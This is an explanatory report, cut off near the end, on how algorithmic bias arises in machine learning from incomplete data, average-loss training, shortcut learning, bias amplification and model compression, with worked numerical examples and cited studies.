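# How algorithmic bias arises in machine learning from incomplete data and unbalanced decision systems

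## How a program learns from its errors, and what counts as bias

Algorithmic bias occurs when a computer program's outputs systematically disadvantage a group of people in a way that people consider unfair. Most research on it since about 2010 concerns machine learning, in which engineers supply past cases instead of writing out the rules for a decision. A procedure called training then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its guesses on those cases come close to the recorded answers. Banks use such programs to estimate who will repay a loan, hospitals to detect disease, employers to sort applications, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Researchers have found programs in several of these fields that treat some groups worse than others, often without anyone intending it.

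Training is the best place to begin because it determines what a program can learn from its records, though bias can enter long before or after it.

### One training step

Suppose a bank wants a program to estimate the risk that a borrower will default, or fail to repay. Each of the bank's past records contains *features*, the facts that the program uses to make its guess, and a *label*, the recorded answer that the program learns to reproduce. The *target* is the quantity that the labels stand for, here default. A very simple program might have one feature (the number of payments the borrower missed last year) and one adjustable number, the weight. It multiplies the two to get its guess.

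One borrower missed 2 payments and later defaulted. The feature is 2 and the label is 1, where 1 means default and 0 means repayment. If the weight starts at 0.2, the guess is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and the error is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

The *loss* is a number that scores how wrong the guess is. Half the squared error is a common choice, and here it comes to ½ × 0.6² = 0.18. Training has to find out which way to move the weight to make this number smaller. Write *w* for the weight, *x* for the feature and *y* for the label, so that the loss is ½(*y* − *wx*)². Its slope with respect to *w* is −(*y* − *wx*)*x*, which is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2. The slope is negative, so a higher weight means a lower loss. Training moves the weight in that direction by a small multiple of the slope, called the step size. With a step size of 0.1:

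new weight = 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.32

The next guess is 0.32 × 2 = 0.64, and the error has dropped to 0.36. Another step reduces it to about 0.22, and with further steps the weight approaches 0.5, where the guess equals the label. The step size must be chosen carefully. A value of 0.5 would have raised the weight to 0.8 and the guess to 1.6, as far above the label as the first guess was below it, and the following step would have moved the weight back to its starting value.

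Quanta Magazine's *What Is Machine Learning?* describes the same cycle of measuring error and making small adjustments for programs of every size, including language models with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Real training also uses many records and aims for a small average loss, so the final weights are a compromise between records that different weights would fit better.

The calculation uses the label only as the number 1. If the borrower had in fact paid, and a clerk had credited the money to the wrong account, the weight would still have gone from 0.2 to 0.32. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), submitted to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, makes this point about hiring. If an employer has rated disabled workers lower than others who performed equally well, a computer trained on those ratings has no independent way to detect it.

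The usual test of a finished program does not reveal the problem either. Developers hold back some of the records and check the program's guesses against them. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, give the example of 1,000 loan records, with 600 for training, 100 for choosing between versions of the program and 300 for the final test. Good results on the 300 mean that the program's guesses match the bank's records for borrowers it was not trained on. If the clerk's mistakes run through all 1,000 records, the program can repeat them and still score well.

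### Labels and rewards

In supervised learning, a program learns from labelled examples. The Mercatus Center's *Algorithms*, a guide for policymakers, describes this as guessing and checking against an answer key. Reinforcement learning has no answer key. The program tries an action and receives a numerical reward, and training makes actions with high rewards more likely. Large language models draw on both approaches. They first learn to predict the next word of a text, and the right answer is the word the writer used. Developers may then train them further on rewards derived from people's ratings of their replies.

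The choice between labels and rewards can change who gets what. The Mercatus guide suggests that a lender that wants to sort applicants into categories might train on labels, while one that wants the highest profit might reward the program for returns. Their systems would be quite different.

Both methods correct only the errors that someone records. An applicant whom the bank turned away has no repayment history and so adds nothing to the loss. Similarly, a program receives no penalty for harm that its reward leaves out. The Mercatus Center imagines a program that is told to move a group of naval vessels with the least fuel and does so by sinking the slow ones. Ordinary omissions work the same way. If a bank rewards a program for profit, the only penalty in training for refusing a reliable borrower is the interest the bank forgoes, and even that is left out unless somebody estimates it.

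### One hundred borrowers

Once a program is in use, "error" can mean several different quantities, and a small invented example shows the differences. Suppose the bank has trained a fuller program and applies it to 100 borrowers whose loans have all ended, half from group A and half from group B. The program gives each borrower a score of 0.1 or 0.6, which estimates the risk of default.

| Group | Score | People | Defaulted | Repaid |
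|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| B | 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 12 |

The *base rate* is the share of people in a group for whom the outcome being predicted actually occurs. In group A, 10 of the 50 people defaulted, so the base rate is 20%. Group B's base rate is 40%, because 20 of its 50 people defaulted.

To turn scores into decisions, the bank sets a *cutoff*, the score at which it starts to act. With a cutoff of 0.5, it would flag everyone who scored 0.6 and refuse them a loan. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom the program wrongly flags. In group A, the program flagged 4 of the 40 people who repaid (10%), and in group B it flagged 12 of the 30 who repaid (40%). The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the outcome whom the program misses. This rate was higher in group A, where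 the program missed 4 of 10 defaulters (40%), than in group B, where it missed 2 of 20 (10%).

A program is *calibrated* if people with the same score default at the same rate, whichever group they belong to. This program is calibrated. Among people who scored 0.6, 60% defaulted in group A and 60% in group B. Among those who scored 0.1, 10% defaulted in each group.

The names of the two error rates depend on which outcome the program predicts. Suresh and Guttag describe a program that predicts who should get a loan, so refusing a deserving applicant is a false negative. They observe that applicants may care most about that error, while lenders may care more about loans to people who never repay them.

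Among these 100 people, then, the scores mean the same thing in both groups, yet a reliable borrower from group B is four times as likely to be refused as one from group A. When base rates differ, it is generally impossible to equalise all such measures at once. The average loss, again as half the squared error, is 0.06 in group A and 0.09 in group B. Ordinary training is designed to reduce only the overall average, 0.075, and takes no account of the cutoff or the differences between the groups.

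### Statistical error, unfair disadvantage and intent

In statistics, an estimate is biased if its average differs from the true value. In the *Introduction* to their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) use the retailer Amazon to illustrate how this differs from the social meaning of bias. If Amazon's estimated delivery times were always a few hours too early, that would be statistical bias, unrelated to social groups. Their example of the social meaning is from 2016, when journalists found that Amazon offered free same-day delivery only in certain neighbourhoods, and that in many US cities Black residents were less than half as likely as White residents to live in those neighbourhoods. Amazon replied that it had chosen the areas for efficiency and cost, and that race was not an explicit factor.

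The textbook treats the disparity as serious without inferring intent from it. Its criteria are whether a disparity is justified and whether it is harmful, and harm depends on history. Few people would have minded if Amazon's system had favoured postcodes ending in an odd digit. But race is a *protected attribute*, a characteristic on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment, and in the United States it is tied to a long record of segregation by neighbourhood.

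The example of the 100 borrowers shows how much the two meanings of bias can differ. The average score in each group equals the default rate in that group, so the scores have no statistical bias at the group level. Whether the fourfold difference in wrongful refusals amounts to algorithmic bias depends on facts outside the table, such as why more people in group B default, how much a refusal harms them and whether the bank had a better way to tell borrowers apart.

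Looking only at decisions can also hide a disadvantage. *Fairness-aware machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2017) describes a program that ranks job applicants and puts every candidate of one nationality above every candidate of another, although the two groups are equally qualified. If the employer can interview everybody, the decisions look equal, but the bias in the ranking may show in the next round, when there are fewer places.

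An employer could deliberately exclude a protected group by searching the data for a *proxy*, a recorded quantity that stands in for another, and using it in a rule that looks neutral. Barocas and Selbst call this masking. They considered it technically possible but not the main worry, since discrimination is already hard to prove and a prejudiced employer gains little from such an expensive way of hiding it. In their view, unequal effects that nobody planned are more common. Evolv, a company that predicted how soon employees would leave, found that distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. Because people of different races often live in different areas, a rule based on distance could have excluded one group disproportionately without any ill will. Evolv noticed this and dropped the factor, but Barocas and Selbst say other companies kept using it.

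### Incomplete data and unbalanced decisions

Žliobaitė hypothesises that programs become discriminatory, without anyone planning it, when flawed training data are combined with a training goal that maximises overall performance. Such a goal does not control who bears the remaining errors.

Data can be incomplete because it lacks certain people, facts about them, or outcomes. An employer's files may contain few older workers who excelled at a job, so a program trained on them has few examples from which to learn to recognise another. The files may record which university an applicant attended but not what the applicant can do. And a bank never finds out whether the people it refused loans would have repaid them.

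A decision system can be unbalanced in how it counts, weighs or checks its errors. If every error counts equally toward the loss, a large group contributes more to the total than a small one. Decisions also depend on how the system weighs different kinds of mistakes. A bank that considers one bad loan as serious as five wrongful refusals will choose a different cutoff from a bank that considers one as serious as the other. Uneven checking affects which errors are found. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a company that monitors one factory more strictly than its others. The company will observe more mistakes there even if the workers are no worse, and may respond by monitoring that factory even more closely.

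This is the report's working definition of "unbalanced", which is not a standard term. The similar word "imbalanced" has a narrower meaning in the technical literature, where it usually describes data in which one outcome is much rarer than another.

Some faults fit under neither heading. An employer who wants to measure the quality of work may have a label for every employee that records only a manager's opinion of it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan consider such errors especially serious because mismeasuring the target always distorts the predictions relative to what people meant to predict, while mismeasuring a feature may not. Their example is "creditworthiness", a concept that lenders created for lending. Since people don't simply have or lack it, a bank has to choose how to define it.

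### How the idea developed

Concern about computers and unequal treatment is older than modern machine learning. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces it to Joseph Weizenbaum, who helped develop an early computer system for the Bank of America in the 1950s. He argued that such systems let large institutions reinforce the hierarchies they already had.

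Researchers still cite the definition and classification of bias that Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published in 1996. They called a computer system biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly, which excludes a consistent but harmless error and a single unlucky decision. They distinguished three types of bias: preexisting bias, which comes from social institutions and practices; technical bias, which comes from technical constraints; and emergent bias, which appears once people use the system in a particular setting.

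In 2013, Toon Calders and Indrė Žliobaitė examined how the learning procedure itself can lead to discrimination. Most methods of data mining, the automated search for patterns in records, assume that the records are correct and represent the population well. Calders and Žliobaitė described realistic scenarios in which these assumptions fail and a procedure guided only by accuracy produces discriminatory decisions, sometimes even after someone has deleted the sensitive attribute. Their examples showed that this can happen but did not measure how often it does. Four years later, Žliobaitė still described the mechanisms as poorly understood and called for a theory of them.

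Lawyers took up the subject with *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), which examined data mining under Title VII, the US ban on employment discrimination. Under the law at the time, a plaintiff could challenge a practice for its unequal effect without proving intent, and the employer could defend it as job-related and a business necessity. The paper argued that this defense would often succeed because data mining is meant to find features that predict outcomes, even where the prediction worked because of earlier prejudice. Barocas and Selbst's 2015 testimony distinguished programs that are "not good enough" from programs that are "too good". The law then had a fairly clear response to inaccurate programs, but much less to offer against accurate ones that picked up an existing inequality.

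Many later papers cite a list of causes from a computer science paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019). It named six sources of harm, and the 2021 version added a seventh, learning bias. Suresh and Guttag wanted to replace the phrase "biased data", which they thought was too vague to point to a remedy. In their example, two colleagues each find that a program does badly by women. One program misses heart attacks in women, and improves when its developer adds more records of female patients. The other rates women as weaker job candidates, and adding records doesn't help because the labels are human ratings, and the new ratings are biased in the same way as the old ones.

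| Source of harm | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data describe the world accurately, and the world is unequal | Text in which "nurse" goes with women and "engineer" with men |
| Representation bias | Some part of the population is too thin in the sample | Records from Boston, for a program used in Indianapolis |
| Measurement bias | A feature or label is a poor proxy, or is less accurate for some groups | Arrests in place of crimes |
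| Aggregation bias | One program covers groups for whom the same fact means different things | Local rap lyrics that a general language tool classes as aggression |
| Learning bias | A choice in training widens a gap in accuracy | A more compact program that keeps common patterns and loses rare ones |
| Evaluation bias | The test data differ from the people the program will serve | Test photographs with few dark-skinned women |
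| Deployment bias | People use the program for something it was not built to do | A score for the risk of reoffending that helps to set the length of a sentence |

Suresh and Guttag acknowledge that the sources can overlap, and several may affect a single program. They also concede that "bias" is a "heavily overloaded term" but keep it mainly because others already use it.

Researchers still use the word "bias" in different senses. In *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) collected 6,520 articles that mention bias together with terms from AI, and sorted the abstracts using software that groups texts by their vocabulary. They ended with 18 topics under four themes: bias in algorithms, in particular applications, in data, and in society and ethics. Some of the articles treat bias as unfairness to people, while others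 treat it as a statistical inefficiency or even a setting to tune for better performance. Several topics did not fit the standard list of six sources.

Some of this divergence arises only because "bias" has unrelated meanings. Jarrahi and colleagues searched for the word, so their collection includes work on "bias fields", which are distortions in brain scans, and on the "biases" of a neural network, which are ordinary adjustable numbers. Neither use refers to discrimination. The harder cases are papers on data and classification, where "reducing bias" might mean a better average or a fairer distribution of errors. A reader who assumes the wrong meaning will misjudge what the method achieved.

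People who use "bias" to mean unfair treatment also disagree about the word. Birhane's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that some critics find "algorithmic bias" too abstract, a mild name for racism or misogyny that makes the damage look accidental. This criticism is in tension with Barocas and Selbst's emphasis on unintended effects. A company may not intend an effect when it builds a program, but if it knows about the effect a year later, keeping the program in use is a decision.

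## Why minimising average error favours the larger group

The 100 borrowers came in two equal groups, so their average loss of 0.075 lay halfway between group A's 0.06 and group B's 0.09. If 90 of them had come from A and 10 from B, with the same loss in each group, the average would have been 0.9 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.063. In general:

average loss = (A's share of the data × A's loss) + (B's share × B's loss), and so on for further groups

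If group A makes up 90% of the training data and group B 10%, a change that lowers A's average loss by 0.01 but raises B's by 0.08 still lowers the overall average, so training favours it. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) uses the term "representation disparity" for a low average loss that hides a high loss in a small group. Its main example is speech recognition, which can be very accurate overall and still make many errors on minority accents.

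Each group's weight in the average error depends on its share of the records, not on how many there are. A bank with 900,000 records from A and 100,000 from B gives the groups the same weights as a bank with 900 and 100. B's data can therefore be accurate and plentiful and still have little influence on the result, which makes this a different problem from having too few examples to learn from. The low weight harms B only if the settings that suit A suit B less well.

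### One cutoff for two groups

Suppose 900 applicants belong to group A and 100 to group B, and in both groups the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Members of A are qualified if they score above 60, and members of B if they score above 40. Perhaps B's members had less coaching for the test, so the same score reflects more ability. That makes 360 qualified people in A and 60 in B. The program has to learn a single cutoff for everyone.

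With a cutoff between 40 and 60, the model can make two kinds of mistake. It accepts unqualified members of A who score between the cutoff and 60, and it rejects qualified members of B who score between 40 and the cutoff. Each point on the scale has nine members of A and one of B, so lowering the cutoff from 60 to 59 adds nine errors in A and removes one in B.

| Shared cutoff | Unqualified A members accepted | Qualified B members rejected | Total errors | Mean of the two groups' error rates |
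|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10% |
| 50 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 40 | 180 | 0 | 180 | 10% |

The program makes the fewest errors at 60, where it is 98% accurate. It makes no mistakes on group A but rejects 20 of group B's 60 qualified members.

The best shared cutoff suits the larger group even when its majority is slim. With 501 people in A and 499 in B, the cutoff would still be 60, and it would jump to 40 as soon as B became the larger group. Hashimoto and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a program must choose one number to serve a group located at −1 and another group at 1. If the loss is the distance from that number to each person, the best choice is exactly the larger group's position. If the loss is the squared distance, the best choice falls between the two groups. With 90% of people at −1 and 10% at 1, it is −0.8, which is still much closer to the majority.

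One possible remedy is *reweighting*, which makes some examples count for more than others during training. Counting each member of B nine times would give the two groups equal weight, but every cutoff from 40 to 60 would then do equally well, as the last column of the table shows. Lowering the cutoff replaces wrongful rejections in B with wrongful acceptances in A, and no cutoff eliminates the errors.

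Only a rule that can differ by group removes these errors, such as a cutoff of 60 for A and 40 for B. Under that rule, a member of B who scores 50 is accepted and a member of A with the same score is rejected. Suresh and Guttag note that it is illegal to factor gender or ethnicity into hiring decisions, whereas in medicine both can matter for understanding a patient's symptoms. Even where the law allows such a rule, it remains morally difficult, because the rejected member of A can object that someone with an identical score got in because of their group. But under the shared cutoff, the 20 qualified members of B who are rejected could object that no qualified member of A was turned away. An employer who finds out why the same score means different things in each group, and records that reason (such as coaching) instead of group membership, may be able to avoid choosing between the two rules.

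The cutoff example is a case of aggregation bias, one of the sources of harm that Suresh and Guttag list. Their medical example is HbA1c, a blood measurement used to diagnose and monitor diabetes. Studies suggest that HbA1c levels differ in complex ways by ethnicity and sex, and the complications of diabetes also differ by ethnicity. A single program that predicts complications may therefore not be the best one for any group, even if the training data represent every group equally. Removing group membership from the records doesn't help, because the program then has no direct way to learn the difference. The remedies Suresh and Guttag list include programs that share some weights across groups and fit others separately, and re-expressing the features so that they mean the same thing for everyone.

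### Shortcuts that work for most examples

A program can also fail a minority through *shortcut learning*, which means relying on a feature that has nothing to do with the task. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes an image program that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, and another that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner. A medical program appeared to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but was relying on markings that differed between hospitals. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the markings were a useful clue on average, but they would mislead the program about a pneumonia patient at a hospital where the disease was rare.

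When several features predict the label, neural networks (programs built from many layers of adjustable weights) tend to rely on the one that is easiest to fit. Developers may not notice, because the test records usually contain the same coincidental link between that feature and the label.

In the standard experiment on this subject, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land, usually matching the bird to its background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. In a second task, the program had to tell blond hair from dark in 162,770 photographs of celebrities, only 1,387 of which showed blond men. The third task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Words such as "never"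 and "nobody" often appeared in the contradictory pairs, so the program could use them as a shortcut.

Each combination of label and misleading feature counted as a group, which gave four groups of birds. Sagawa and colleagues compared standard training with two alternatives. One was reweighting, done by drawing examples from every group equally often. The other was *worst-group training*, which minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, instead of the average loss. It does this by keeping a weight for each group and raising the weights of groups with high losses, so that examples from those groups lead to larger corrections. In the two-group example above, it would set the cutoff at 50, where each group has an error rate of 10%, but the total number of errors would rise from 20 to 100.

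The table gives the percentage of correct answers overall and then in the worst group.

| Task | Standard training | Reweighting by group | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| Hair colour | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| Sentence pairs | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

Worst-group training lowered overall accuracy by one to four percentage points and raised accuracy in the worst group by 11 to 41 points. Reweighting did nearly as well on the pictures, but on the sentences it did slightly worse than standard training on both measures. There, it appeared to give the rare group too much weight and the others too little. Reweighting fixes the groups' weights in advance, usually by size, but a small group is not necessarily the hardest to fit.

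These gains depended on the training settings, which complicates the weighted-average argument. With ordinary settings, the networks were large enough to fit practically every training example, including the 56 waterbirds on land. The training loss was then close to zero in every group, so changing the groups' weights had little effect. On the hair-colour task, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with or without worst-group training. The networks had memorised the rare examples rather than learning patterns that applied to new ones.

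Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the networks from fitting every training example, either by penalising large weights or by stopping training early. With early stopping, standard training classified only 7% of the worst group of birds correctly, on both new and training pictures. The network could not fit every example, and minimising the weighted average error led it to misclassify most of the rare ones. Worst-group training with the same early stopping reached 86% on new pictures.

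Later work has reproduced the basic finding. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), standard training scored 90.7% on average on the bird task and 64.9% in the worst group, very close to the 2019 worst-group figure. On a harder version, where the background always matched the bird during training, the scores fell to 74.8% and 46.4%. Both the bird and the celebrity tests remain in use, and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) includes worst-group training among the methods it compares.

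Recent work suggests that the remedies are less reliable outside these tests. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the minority group between training and testing, for example by altering the mix of bird species. Most existing methods then lost accuracy in the worst group, so protecting "waterbirds on land" as a group evidently does not protect every kind of waterbird. One method that had done very well on the original celebrity photographs dropped by about 34.7%.

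Delzer and Bender studied training with scarce examples, which is often the situation in medicine. Most of their tests used 800 training pictures, with 8 in each of the smallest groups, and 200 pictures for choosing between settings, with 2 in each of those groups. Accuracy on two pictures can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so it is a poor guide to which setting is best. Worst-group training also requires knowing the group of every example, which real collections seldom record. An automated tool for finding the groups worked poorly when the misleading feature was complex. The most consistent method in their comparison added copies of the training pictures, altered to break the link between the shortcut and the label. Their study is not a direct repeat of the 2019 experiment, because they used worst-group training to repair networks that had already learned the shortcut, while Sagawa and colleagues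 used it from the start.

### When a badly served group leaves

So far the groups' shares have been fixed. Hashimoto and colleagues asked what happens if people stop using a service that makes too many mistakes for them. The service then has less data from their group, the group's share of the average falls, and the next version of the program may serve the group even worse. In their model, the number of users in a group in the next round is the current number multiplied by the fraction who stay, plus newcomers, and the fraction who stay falls as the group's loss rises.

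In one simulation, two groups started with equal numbers and equally good predictions, but small random differences were enough to upset the balance. In most runs of standard training, one group rapidly lost accuracy after about 300 rounds. A method that gives extra weight to examples with high losses, and ignores examples whose loss is below a threshold, kept accuracy at about 80%. Unlike the worst-group training described above, this method doesn't need to know who belongs to which group.

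They then tested the idea on software that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained versions on 366,361 tweets, with varying proportions in African-American English, and recruited 1,000 people online to retype tweets with the software's help. Among people typing African-American English tweets, the new method raised the share who said they would keep using the system from 0.7 to 0.85, and median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5. Both measures fell slightly among people typing the other tweets.

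The researchers in this study simulated departures from the survey answers, so no participants left a real service. They also assigned the tweets that participants typed, so the participants did not necessarily speak the dialect they were typing. The experiment supports the claim that people are less willing to keep using a tool that handles a text badly, but it is weaker evidence that real groups shrink as the model predicts. A follow-up, *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), used the same kind of model to study how groups' shares change under different fairness rules.

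Hashimoto and colleagues also warned against using their method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not be those who have suffered discrimination. A high loss can also come from a wrong label, or from someone who deliberately feeds the system bad data. The 2025 comparison in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement* includes a similar method, which concentrates on high-loss examples without knowing their groups. The method raised accuracy in the worst-performing group of birds from 64.9% to 73.1% without lowering average accuracy. This gain was much smaller than those Sagawa and colleagues achieved when they knew the groups.

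### Exaggerating a skew in the data

Minimising errors can also make a program's outputs more lopsided than its training data. Suppose that 67% of the people cooking in a set of photographs are women, and that a new photograph is too unclear to show who is cooking. Guessing "woman" every time would be right in 67% of such cases. Guessing "woman" at random 67% of the time would match the data's proportions but be right in only about 56%. A program that minimises errors would therefore guess "woman" for every unclear photograph.

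Clear pictures weaken this effect, since the program can see who is there. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured how much of it remained in a program that named the activity in a picture and the person doing it. Men were the cook in 33% of the training pictures of cooking but in only 16% of the program's answers. Across all the activities, the skew towards the already more common gender grew by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and in a second task, recognising objects, by 3.6 points. The skew grew in only 45.75% of the activities, and it grew more where the training data were already heavily skewed.

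Their remedy left the trained program alone and adjusted its answers as a batch, so that the gender ratio for each activity stayed close to the ratio in the training data. This cut the average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. It did not try to correct the original skew, so if the training pictures show twice as many women cooking as men, the adjusted answers should show about the same ratio.

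Recent research has turned to programs that generate pictures, where amplification has additional causes. Many of these programs turn random noise into a picture step by step, and the developer chooses how many steps to take and how to take them. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) varied such settings without changing the data or the weights, and found that the settings could make bias larger or smaller.

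Another setting, called guidance, makes a picture follow its written prompt more closely by pushing it away from what the program would draw without a prompt. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) traces part of the gender skew in pictures of occupations to this step. In the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, guidance strengthened the real-world majority in 75.0% of the cases tested for mostly male occupations and 70.8% for mostly female ones. The researchers' explanation is that pictures made without a prompt lean towards women, so pushing away from them favours men. When they reduced that lean, the difference between male and female occupations in how much guidance strengthened the majority shrank from 3.8 percentage points to 0.3.

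However, models don't always amplify bias. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compares generated pictures of workers with labour statistics. The generator Gen-4 exaggerated the gender skew of US occupations by 43.81%, while two others, Nova Canvas and Titan G1 V2, reduced it. In *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers 10 models and 3 datasets, between 15% and 44% of the measured effects were larger than in the real world, depending on the model. Both studies compare models with the real world, so unlike Zhao and colleagues, they can't separate a skew that training added from one already in the training data.

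### What compression removes

Developers often shrink a trained network so it can run on a phone or other small device. *Pruning* deletes the weights closest to zero, and *quantization* stores each weight with fewer digits. Both can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) tested whether the remaining loss of accuracy is spread evenly across groups, using the task of recognising blond hair in the same celebrity photographs. Blond women made up 14% of the training pictures and blond men 0.85%.

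Pruning 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. But the false positive rate, the share of people without blond hair whom the program labelled blond, rose by 49.54% for men and 6.32% for women. For men not categorised as "young", it roughly doubled. Hooker and colleagues concluded that compression sacrifices performance on rare features to preserve overall accuracy.

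The percentages are relative to low starting points. In absolute terms, the rate rose from 0.93% to about 1.4% for men, and from 4.12% to about 4.4% for women. The false negative rate, however, rose more for women. The full network already missed 63% of blond men and 19% of blond women, and pruning raised those figures to about 68% and 27%. The overall error rate rose by roughly a quarter for both sexes. The experiment clearly shows that a stable average can hide uneven damage. Its evidence that the smaller group always suffers most is less consistent, and is stronger for older men than for men as a whole.

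Follow-up work supports the claim with qualifications. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of pruning methods, reports that quantization affects classes much more evenly than pruning does. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), one measure of bias in recognising a "big nose" rose from 1.9 in the full network to 8.6 after pruning removed 99.5% of the weights, while the same measure for "bangs" stayed near zero. A developer can't assume either result and has to test the compressed program on each group.

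### Is the algorithm neutral?

Many computer scientists have held that a learning procedure is only mathematics and that any bias comes from the data. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2025) discusses a dispute from June 2020 about a program for sharpening blurred photographs, which had turned a picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and that the same program trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, was among those who disagreed.

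LeCun's argument is partly right, because changing the data can remove some of these problems entirely. The rule "minimise the average loss" contains nothing about race or sex, and if both groups in the cutoff example had been qualified above 60, following it would have produced no errors in either group. If waterbirds had appeared on land as often as on water, the background would have been useless as a shortcut.

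But in the cutoff example as it stands, the data are accurate, complete and representative of the population. The 20 wrongful rejections come from applying a chosen goal (fewest total errors) and a chosen restriction (one cutoff) to those data. Stinson gives a similar example from clustering, the automatic sorting of data points into groups. A common method places a chosen number of centres to minimise the total distance from the points to their nearest centre. If it has two centres to place, and the data contain a large, spread-out group and a small one some way off, it can put both centres in the large group. When researchers changed the goal, each group got its own centre.

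The same thing happened outside the laboratory in Britain in 2020, when the pandemic cancelled school-leaving exams and the authorities used a statistical model to adjust the grades that teachers had proposed. The model tied each school's results so closely to its past record that a student could not receive the top grade if nobody at the school had ever earned it. Stinson argues that the model itself was at fault, because the data included every school's record and past exam results were arguably less biased than teachers' grades.

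The evidence on compression and on image generators also suggests that a program's design can contribute to bias, because the outputs changed while the training data stayed the same. Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, argues that changing the design can be less burdensome than collecting comprehensive data. Design choices include how long to train and whether to use differential privacy, which adds random noise to protect the people in the data and can lower accuracy for underrepresented groups. *Bias in the Machine?* summarises Hooker as arguing that fixing bias through the data requires developers to know in advance which attributes matter and to have reliable labels for them. Standard worst-group training avoids the need for more data but has the same two requirements.

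Someone could accept all this and still defend average accuracy. Lowering the cutoff from 60 to 50 prevents the rejection of 10 qualified members of B but also leads to the acceptance of 90 unqualified members of A. That is a bad trade if accepting an unqualified person does serious harm, as it might in a test for airline pilots, but it may be a good one if the only result is an extra interview. Stinson argues that maximising average accuracy already involves a judgment about such trades, one that tends to favour the majority. Worst-group training involves a judgment too, and Hashimoto and colleagues connect theirs to the philosopher John Rawls's view that a just society makes its worst-off members as well off as possible. They acknowledge that the standard objections to Rawls, including the charge of extreme aversion to risk, also apply to their approach, and they leave that debate open.

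## People missing from the training data

A program can serve a group badly even when it has plenty of records from that group, but when it has very few, the patterns it finds may also be due to chance. If a bank has only 10 records from group B, for example, any pattern in them may depend on which 10 people happened to borrow.

Suppose half of all borrowers in group B default, and the bank estimates this rate from its records. With 10 records, the estimate will typically be off by about 16 percentage points, and the bank could easily find 3 or 7 defaulters and estimate 30% or 70%. With 100 records the typical error is 5 points, and with 1,000 it is 1.6. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so quadrupling the records only halves it. A real program has to estimate such quantities for many combinations of features, and it soon has too few examples of any one combination.

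### Skewed samples and small groups

Sometimes a group has too few records because the sampling missed it. Suresh and Guttag give the example of data collected through smartphone apps, which under-represents older and poorer people because they are less likely to own smartphones. Another of their examples is ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs widely used to train and compare image programs. About 45% of the photographs come from the United States, and most of the rest come from elsewhere in North America or from Western Europe. China accounts for 1% and India for 2.1%. A program trained on ImageNet was worse at recognising several categories, including "bridegroom", in pictures from Pakistan or India than in Western ones.

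A representative sample can also contain too few members of a group. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people will include about 50 of its members. Suresh and Guttag point out that a program trained on this sample will probably be less reliable for that group, even though the sample matches the population.

More representative sampling would fix the smartphone data, but it can't help when the sample already matches the population. In that case, the developer needs either a much larger sample or one that deliberately overrepresents the group.

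### Noise, bias and variance

A shortage of examples is only one possible reason for a gap in error between groups. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) proposed finding the reasons for a gap before changing the program, because many fairness methods that narrow the gap also reduce accuracy somewhat. That loss is hard to justify in intensive care, for example.

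Their method imagines training the same kind of program many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size. *Variance* is the error that arises because the guesses change from one sample to the next. *Bias*, here in the statistician's sense, is the error that arises because the program's typical guess differs from the best guess anyone could make from the recorded features. *Noise* is the error that even the best guess would make, since people with identical records can have different outcomes. For each group:

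expected error = noise + bias + variance

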